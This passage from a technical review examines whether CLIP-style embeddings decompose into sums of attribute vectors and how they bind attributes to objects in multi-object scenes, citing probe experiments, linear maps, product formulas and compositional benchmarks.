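The rotation is the same for all inputs and leaves the angles between phrases unchanged. Peirone and colleagues measured how well the sums preserved the original embeddings' choices in a test where the model had to pick which of five video clips matched a description. The sums scored 67% without a rotation, 78% with one and 80% with an unrestricted linear map. A single rotation therefore gave much of the improvement seen with the unrestricted map, although the rest of the model was also retrained each time. The weights agreed best with human judgements of which videos were similar when there was no rotation, and worst when the map was unrestricted.

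In these methods, the sum replaces the picture's embedding and the captions stay as they are, whereas in the earlier classification tests the sums replaced the class vectors. Replacing the picture's embedding loses more information:

| Task, with a small CLIP model | Original embeddings | SpLiCE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| naming the object in ImageNet pictures | 61.9% | 42.9% | 48.0% |
| finding the caption for a COCO photograph | 51.9% | 32.3% | 41.8% |
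| finding the COCO photograph for a caption | 47.5% | 29.9% | 33.6% |

The loss was even greater for recognising flower species, where accuracy with GRACE fell from 63% to 32%. GRACE's vocabulary came from captions of ImageNet pictures, which may lack the words to tell similar flowers apart.

A phrase can have a large weight even if what it names isn't in the picture. Peirone and colleagues found that "tokyo" was the strongest phrase for pictures of rickshaws, and that "chile" and "indonesia" ranked high for volcanoes.

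## Scenes with several objects: what a sum of attributes cannot express

An additive decomposition gives each picture one value per factor, such as one colour and one shape. A picture of a red square and a blue circle has two of each. The simplest way to extend the sum is to add the vectors for everything in the scene:

u(red square and blue circle) = u₀ + u(red) + u(square) + u(blue) + u(circle)

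For a blue square and a red circle, the sum is

u(blue square and red circle) = u₀ + u(blue) + u(square) + u(red) + u(circle).

These are the same five vectors in a different order, so the two scenes have the same embedding and no classifier can distinguish them. Rescaling the sum to length one doesn't help, and neither does the spherical decomposition, because both start from the same sum.

Binding means representing which attribute belongs to which object. Researchers often call a model without this ability a "bag of words", because it represents what is in a scene but not how its parts go together.

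### The interaction term carries the pairing

A scene could instead be the sum of one vector per object, such as u(red square) + u(blue circle). On a grid of two colours and two shapes, the difference between the two scenes is then

[u(red square) + u(blue circle)] − [u(blue square) + u(red circle)] = 4 r(red, square),

where r is the interaction term. If the four single objects formed a perfect parallelogram, r would be zero and the pairing would be lost.

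Using different vectors for "red on the left" and "red on the right" solves only part of the problem. The two scenes now have different embeddings if the square is always on the left. But if it can be on either side, a linear probe can't recover its colour. Four scenes are possible with a square and a circle side by side, one red and one blue. The square is red in two of them, once on each side, and blue in the other two. The two red-square embeddings have the same sum as the two blue-square embeddings, so no linear score can be positive for both scenes with a red square and negative for both with a blue one.

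### Matching pictures to captions

In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022), Yuksekgonul and colleagues introduced a benchmark called ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order). A model must choose between a correct caption and one with its parts wrongly arranged. Several models scored at or below chance.

Lewis and colleagues (2024) tested binding with rendered scenes, where the label "purple sphere" can closely match a picture of a purple cube and a yellow sphere, even though the picture contains no purple sphere. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Is CLIP ideal?*. Two CLIP models scored 22% and 20%, and SigLIP scored 13%, all below the 25% expected from guessing.

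Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *CLIP behaves like a bag-of-words model cross-modally but not uni-modally*, tested only whether CLIP matches attributes to the right objects. They gave it two captions for each image, the correct one and the same caption with the attributes swapped. CLIP chose correctly for 56% of CLEVR scenes. On PUG:SPAR and PUG:SPARE, two sets of photorealistic pictures of coloured animals, it scored 51% and 50%, about what guessing would give.

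### Probes find the pairing in each encoder

This failure could mean that the embeddings don't contain the pairing, or that they contain it in a form that matching images with captions doesn't use. To find out which, Koishigarina and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each kind of object. The probe for cubes, for example, was trained to predict the cube's colour, whatever the colour of the other object.

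On new CLEVR scenes, the probes were right 96% of the time for images and 100% for captions. On PUG:SPARE they reached 95% and 100%. A model that could identify both colours in a scene but not which object had which would be right about half the time, which is a fairer baseline than the 12.5% expected from guessing randomly among eight colours.

The researchers also trained encoders to recognise attributes without associating them with objects. Probes on these encoders still reached 66% for images and 85% for captions, so a network can retain some information about which attribute belongs to which object even if its training doesn't require it. CLIP's results are clearly higher.

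The probes were tested on new scenes, but the individual objects must have appeared in their training data, because a probe can't learn to identify red cubes without examples of them. The results therefore show that the embeddings encode which attributes belong to which object, but not whether this pairing follows a rule that extends to unseen objects.

With more objects in the scene, accuracy stayed above 80% for captions and fell from about 90% to about 60% for images. In another test, a classifier had to detect a single red sphere among green spheres and red cubes. It was more than 80% accurate with up to 35 objects, while matching with captions stayed at chance. This is weaker evidence of binding than it seems, because a model could also solve the task by only counting attributes. Red objects outnumber cubes only when the red sphere is present.

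### A linear map between the encoders

Take two images i₁ and i₂ that differ only in the pairing, with captions t₁ and t₂. The first image's preference for its own caption is i₁·t₁ − i₁·t₂, and the second's is i₂·t₂ − i₂·t₁. Together they add up to

(i₁ − i₂)·(t₁ − t₂).

Both differences can be large enough for a probe to detect, but if they are at right angles, the total is zero and at least one of the two images scores no higher with its own caption than with the other.

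Koishigarina and colleagues tried to correct this by multiplying every caption embedding by one matrix. They left both encoders unchanged and trained only the matrix, with exchanged captions among the wrong answers. The table shows how often the model then chose the correct caption over the exchanged one in test scenes:

| Dataset | Original CLIP | With the linear map | All of CLIP retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
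| CLEVR | 58% | 95% | 100% |
| PUG:SPAR | 53% | 97% | 100% |
| PUG:SPARE | 50% | 94% | 100% |

The cosine similarity between the weights of the image and caption probes also rose, from 0.20 to 0.75 on CLEVR and from 0.09 to 0.65 on PUG:SPARE.

CLIP's training does little to align image and text embeddings on which attribute belongs to which object. A batch rarely includes the same caption with the attributes swapped, so recognising the objects and attributes is usually enough to find the right caption.

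The gains were smaller for real photographs. A map trained on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, raised accuracy on ARO's attribute test from 63% to 69%. On captions with swapped parts in the SugarCrepe benchmark, it raised accuracy from 62% to 74%. NegCLIP, a CLIP model with all its weights retrained on similar wrong captions, reached 71% and 75%. Retraining the encoders added little to what the map achieved on these tests, and attributes in photographs remained difficult for both methods.

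### Scenes as sums of object vectors

In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh examined how embeddings store the pairing. They gave each object, such as a red cube, the average embedding of all scenes that contain it, and tested how well the sum of two such vectors reproduces a scene. They also tried separate averages for each position in the scene or caption. These are the values of R²:

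| Input | Encoder | One vector per object | One vector per object and position |
|---|---|---|---|
| captions | CLIP | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| captions | untrained | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| PUG:SPARE pictures | CLIP | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| PUG:SPARE pictures | DINOv2 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| PUG:SPARE pictures | untrained | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| CLEVR pictures | CLIP | 0.78 | 0.83 |

With random vectors in place of the embeddings, R² was 0.01, so the good fit doesn't come from having many free vectors. As with single objects, the results for untrained networks show that part of the fit comes from the form of the input.

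Sums of factor vectors, such as separate vectors for colour and animal, did almost as well. With separate vectors for each position, they reached an R² of 0.84 for captions and 0.71 for PUG:SPARE pictures. Knowing which factor values belong to the same object therefore explains only 8 and 13 percentage points more of the variance, respectively. An embedding can be largely additive and still encode which colour goes with which animal in the small remainder.

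Object vectors also allow edits. To turn the cube in a scene from red to green, one subtracts the vector for a red cube and adds the vector for a green cube. An edit succeeded if the nearest real embedding belonged to the intended scene. The results depended heavily on whether the two objects in the original scene had a colour or shape in common:

| Input | Encoder | No value in common | A value in common |
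|---|---|---|---|
| captions | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 99% | 73% |
| CLEVR pictures | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 100% | 38% |
| CLEVR pictures | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 10% |
| CLEVR pictures | DINO | 89% | 30% |

For CLEVR scenes without a common value, vectors computed from pictures of single objects worked almost as well, at 97% for the smaller CLIP model. This supports the idea that an object contributes much the same vector in different scenes.

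The researchers suggest that objects that share an attribute value interfere with each other. A scene with two red objects may not contain the vector for "red" at twice the strength, so subtracting a red cube would also remove some of the other object's red. This fits their finding that weaker edits, which subtract and add only part of each object vector, often worked better in such scenes.

The sums also worked for scenes with three objects, though less well. R² was 0.72 on CLEVR, and the sum was closest to the right scene in 76% of cases, and in 65% when objects partly hid one another. In 625 generated pictures of patterned objects, such as a striped mug next to a floral vase, the sum identified the right scene 54% of the time. These pictures varied more in shape, size and colour than the others.

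Sums that fit the embeddings well don't necessarily work as search queries. *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026) reports a test of queries that merged separate text embeddings for each object. Retrieval was near-perfect for individual objects, but merged queries did much worse than ordinary captions. Of 1,000 queries, 998 became worse on at least one attribute. When matching by colour improved, matching by shape became worse in 81% of cases. One difference from the successful edits is that these vectors came from texts about single objects, not from averages over whole scenes. In classification, encoded single words likewise did worse than ideal words.

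### What remains after subtracting the factor vectors

To locate the pairing, *How can embedding models bind concepts?* subtracted different parts of CLIP's embeddings and trained new linear probes on what was left. The probes were trained to predict either the separate factor values in a scene or its complete objects.

| Subtracted from the embedding | Captions: factor values | Captions: objects | Images: factor values | Images: objects |
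|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 100% | 100% | 94% | 96% |
| factor vectors of the scene | 6% | 99% | 5% | 85% |
| object vectors of the scene | 5% | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| factor vectors of randomly chosen values | 92% | 99% | 99% | 97% |

After the scene's factor vectors were subtracted, the probes could detect hardly any colours or shapes but could still identify most of the objects. Both results are possible because the probes are linear. A scene with a red cube contains something red, but a linear probe for "red" needs a direction common to red objects of all shapes. The interaction terms of the red objects sum to zero over all shapes, so they have no such direction. Each red object can still have a distinct interaction term, which a probe for that object can detect. The pairing of colours with shapes must therefore be in the non-additive part of the embedding.

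The untrained network complicates the result for images, because its object accuracy fell only from 71% to 66% when the researchers subtracted the factor vectors. Much of the non-additive information therefore doesn't depend on training. The figures for CLIP also vary. A second table in the paper, for PUG:SPARE, gives 88% before the subtraction and 73% after.

### CLIP's pairing doesn't extend to unseen objects

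If the non-additive part followed a simple rule, it should be possible to learn the rule from some objects and predict the others. The researchers tested this by training small networks, each with one hidden layer of 64 to 4,096 units, to predict CLIP's embedding of a scene from the colours and shapes in it. The test scenes contained only objects that were absent from the small networks' training data, though CLIP's own training data may have included them.

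Probes recovered the factor values from the predicted embeddings with more than 80% accuracy once the network had trained on over 30% of the objects. But even the best networks got the objects right in no more than about 20% of scenes, and methods based on decision trees did no better. The researchers conclude that CLIP combines attributes into objects in a complex way that differs from one combination to another.

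This would help explain why images and captions don't match. Encoders that followed the same simple rule would treat a new object in the same way, but if each has its own arrangement for every combination, nothing ensures that the two agree.

The picture datasets have only 24 or 96 different objects, which may be too few to learn even a fairly simple rule. But the captions cover at least 100 objects, and accuracy on them was also about 21%. The researchers also acknowledge that a rule may be complex for one kind of predictor and simple for another.

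### Encoders that learn to pair attributes

The researchers then trained encoders from scratch to see whether this failure is inevitable. Each model had two transformers of about 20 million parameters, one for scenes and one for descriptions of objects or single attributes. As in CLIP, the models used cosine similarity to match descriptions to scenes. The scenes had one or two objects and consisted of symbols instead of pixels.

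The encoders' own training data did not include the objects in the test scenes, so these objects were unseen in the strict sense. To pass, a model had to rank the real objects above objects made by swapping attribute values between them.

The models needed to train on only a small share of the possible objects to recognise the separate values in these scenes. Pairing the values correctly required a larger share, but that share fell as the number of possible objects grew, from about 50% with 400 objects to about 30% with 2,500 or more. With 125,000 objects, accuracy jumped from below chance to nearly perfect as the share seen in training rose from 30% to 40%. In the single-object training experiments, too, the share of combinations seen in training didn't alone determine how well a network generalised.

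These models had an important advantage over CLIP because their training included wrong answers with swapped attributes, which penalised them for ignoring which attribute belonged to which object. The results show that two encoders compared by cosine similarity can learn to bind attributes to objects, but not that they would learn this from web captions.

The main findings also held for encoders trained on pixels. Each object was a coloured square with a coloured border, and there were 50 options for each colour. The images had added noise, and the squares could overlap. These images are still far simpler than photographs.

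### A product for each object

Small networks could predict the embeddings of the successful models, including those of unseen objects. To find out what rule these models follow, the researchers compared three formulas. The first was a sum of factor vectors, which failed to identify objects. The second added a product for each object:

v₁(red) ∘ v₁(square) + v₂(blue) ∘ v₂(circle)

Here ∘ multiplies two vectors element by element, and the subscripts stand for the first and second object. Suppose each vector is a single number, 1 for red or square and −1 for blue or circle. The four numbers add up to zero for both pairings. But multiplying each object's colour by its shape and adding the results gives 1·1 + (−1)·(−1) = 2 for the red square and blue circle, and (−1)·1 + 1·(−1) = −2 for the blue square and red circle.

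The third formula multiplied all four vectors together and fitted best, especially with many possible objects. It can distinguish the two pairings only because each position has its own vectors. If the positions shared vectors, the product would be the same for both pairings, since order doesn't affect the result of multiplication any more than it does addition.

A product can extend to unseen objects because it needs vectors only for the individual attribute values. If a model has learned the vector for "red" from red squares and the vector for "circle" from blue circles, it can compute the term for a red circle. If it instead used a separate, unrelated vector for every object, it would have to train on red circles first.

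Among about 500 models, those that did better on unseen objects were also easier to approximate with the third formula. The two measures probably overlap, because a formula is unlikely to predict the right object from embeddings that don't identify it. The same formula recovered separate factor values from CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings, but almost no objects.

### Naming attributes and pairing them

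These results seem to conflict with the theorem that probes can recognise all unseen combinations, and agree exactly, only if the embeddings are additive. But the theorem is about naming the attributes of a single object, while binding is about pairing the attributes of several. One set of embeddings can do both, as this made-up example shows:

| | square | circle |
|---|---|---|
| **red** | (1, 1, 0.5) | (1, −1, −0.5) |
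| **blue** | (−1, 1, −0.5) | (−1, −1, 0.5) |

Each object is represented by three numbers. The first is 1 or −1 depending on colour, the second is 1 or −1 depending on shape, and the third is half their product. An additive fit has an R² of 8/9, or about 0.89, and colour and shape probes trained on any three of the four objects classify the fourth correctly. If scenes are sums of objects, a red square and a blue circle give (0, 0, 1), while a blue square and a red circle give (0, 0, −1). The first two numbers are enough to identify a single object's attributes, but these two scenes differ only in the third, which records which colour goes with which shape.

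The example violates the theorem's condition that the probes agree exactly. Exact agreement would force the third number to be zero, and the pairing would then be lost, at least in scenes that are exact sums of their objects. The theorem's ideal case therefore conflicts with binding in such scenes, but roughly additive embeddings can allow both binding and generalisation. In this example, the third number could grow to about 0.7 before the probes began to misclassify unseen combinations.

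### The argument that the two aims conflict

Kang and colleagues argue that the conflict is unavoidable. They claim to prove that no embedding space like CLIP's can represent the basic content of images and also handle binding, spatial relations or negation. Their argument about binding has three steps:

1. The best unit vector for an image with two objects is the rescaled sum of the objects' own vectors. It maximises the similarity to these two objects and keeps the similarity to all others low.
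2. The vector for a red car is the car vector, slightly shortened, plus a multiple of the text vector for "red". The multiple depends only on the angle between "car" and "red", so a ball at the same angle to "red" gets the same addition.
3. Adding the objects' vectors then gives the same result for a red car and a black ball as for a black car and a red ball.

The last step repeats the swap argument and depends on the second step, which assumes that objects have no interaction term. Kang and colleagues allow for deviations but model them as random noise, and in their simulations the two scenes still had a cosine of about 1. This result doesn't rule out a small but systematic difference that a linear map could amplify, like the third number in the example above. The first step is also stricter than their own condition. It requires an image's vector to be the best possible one, while their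 condition requires only that an image match the objects in it better than other objects.

*How can embedding models bind concepts?* disputes the trade-off. Its models trained from scratch also compare vectors by cosine, yet they recognised both attributes and objects almost perfectly. This is a counterexample for binding, but the experiments didn't cover spatial relations or negation.

Kang and colleagues also write that transforming CLIP's embeddings can't fix the problem. In support, they report that CLIP remained near chance on two tests of spatial relations after they retrained it on their synthetic data. For attributes, however, Koishigarina and colleagues' linear map worked very well on synthetic scenes.

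In practice, improving binding may still reduce accuracy on other tasks. The linear map slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary image classification. Kang and colleagues' own solution compares every word with every part of the image and passes the resulting table of similarities to a small network. One version raised accuracy on Lewis and colleagues' binding test from 20% to 40% but lowered accuracy in recognising flower species from 68% to 44%. These losses in accuracy might come from the small amount of extra training and not from any limit on what embeddings can represent.

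### Joint and separate tests of current models

Longer captions cause difficulties besides binding. Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models*, compared how well models handle a whole caption and its separate parts. They wrote captions from lists of the objects, attributes and relations in each photograph. For a caption with six elements, they made six wrong versions, each with one element replaced. The model passed the joint test if it preferred the true caption to all six. To pass the separate test, it had to make the same six distinctions correctly using short sentences about one element each.

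These are the results for captions with six elements, all of them objects or attributes:

| Model | Joint test | Separate test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 22.7% | 25.5% |
| SigLIP 2 | 21.9% | 36.9% |
| PE-CLIP | 30.6% | 32.0% |
| BLIP | 29.0% | 30.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding | 17.3% | 31.5% |
| NegCLIP | 28.8% | 25.2% |
| CE-CLIP | 44.2% | 20.5% |

SigLIP 2 and Qwen3-VL-Embedding lost about 15 percentage points when they had to judge the whole caption. NegCLIP and CE-CLIP, which were trained on deliberately wrong captions, did better on the joint test, perhaps partly because it resembles their training.

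The joint test doesn't measure binding, although Gandhi and colleagues describe the gap as a binding difficulty. None of the wrong captions swap attributes between objects. A wrong caption might make a dark brown sofa white, but only if the list for the photograph mentions nothing white. A model that registers colours without connecting them to objects can therefore reject that caption.

Accuracy fell steeply as captions grew longer. With twelve elements, OpenCLIP passed 7.5% of the joint tests and 9.6% of the separate ones. Much of this decline comes from the number of distinctions required, since a model that gets each of twelve right 82% of the time will get all twelve right only about 9% of the time.

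A second experiment avoided this problem by using four wrong captions regardless of caption length. In captions with only objects and attributes, each additional attribute lowered accuracy on attributes by 2.4 to 4.0 points, depending on the model, while additional objects made little difference or helped slightly. Accuracy also fell for NegCLIP and CE-CLIP, so their training on wrong captions didn't remove the effect.

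Kang and colleagues found that the more labelled objects a photograph contains, the less similar its embedding is to each object's label. Beyond six to eight objects, the labels matched the photograph about as well as they matched random noise. This decline could occur if the embedding is a rescaled sum of one vector per object. When m such vectors are equally long and at right angles to one another, the cosine between their sum and each vector is 1/√m, which is 0.71 for two objects and 0.35 for eight.
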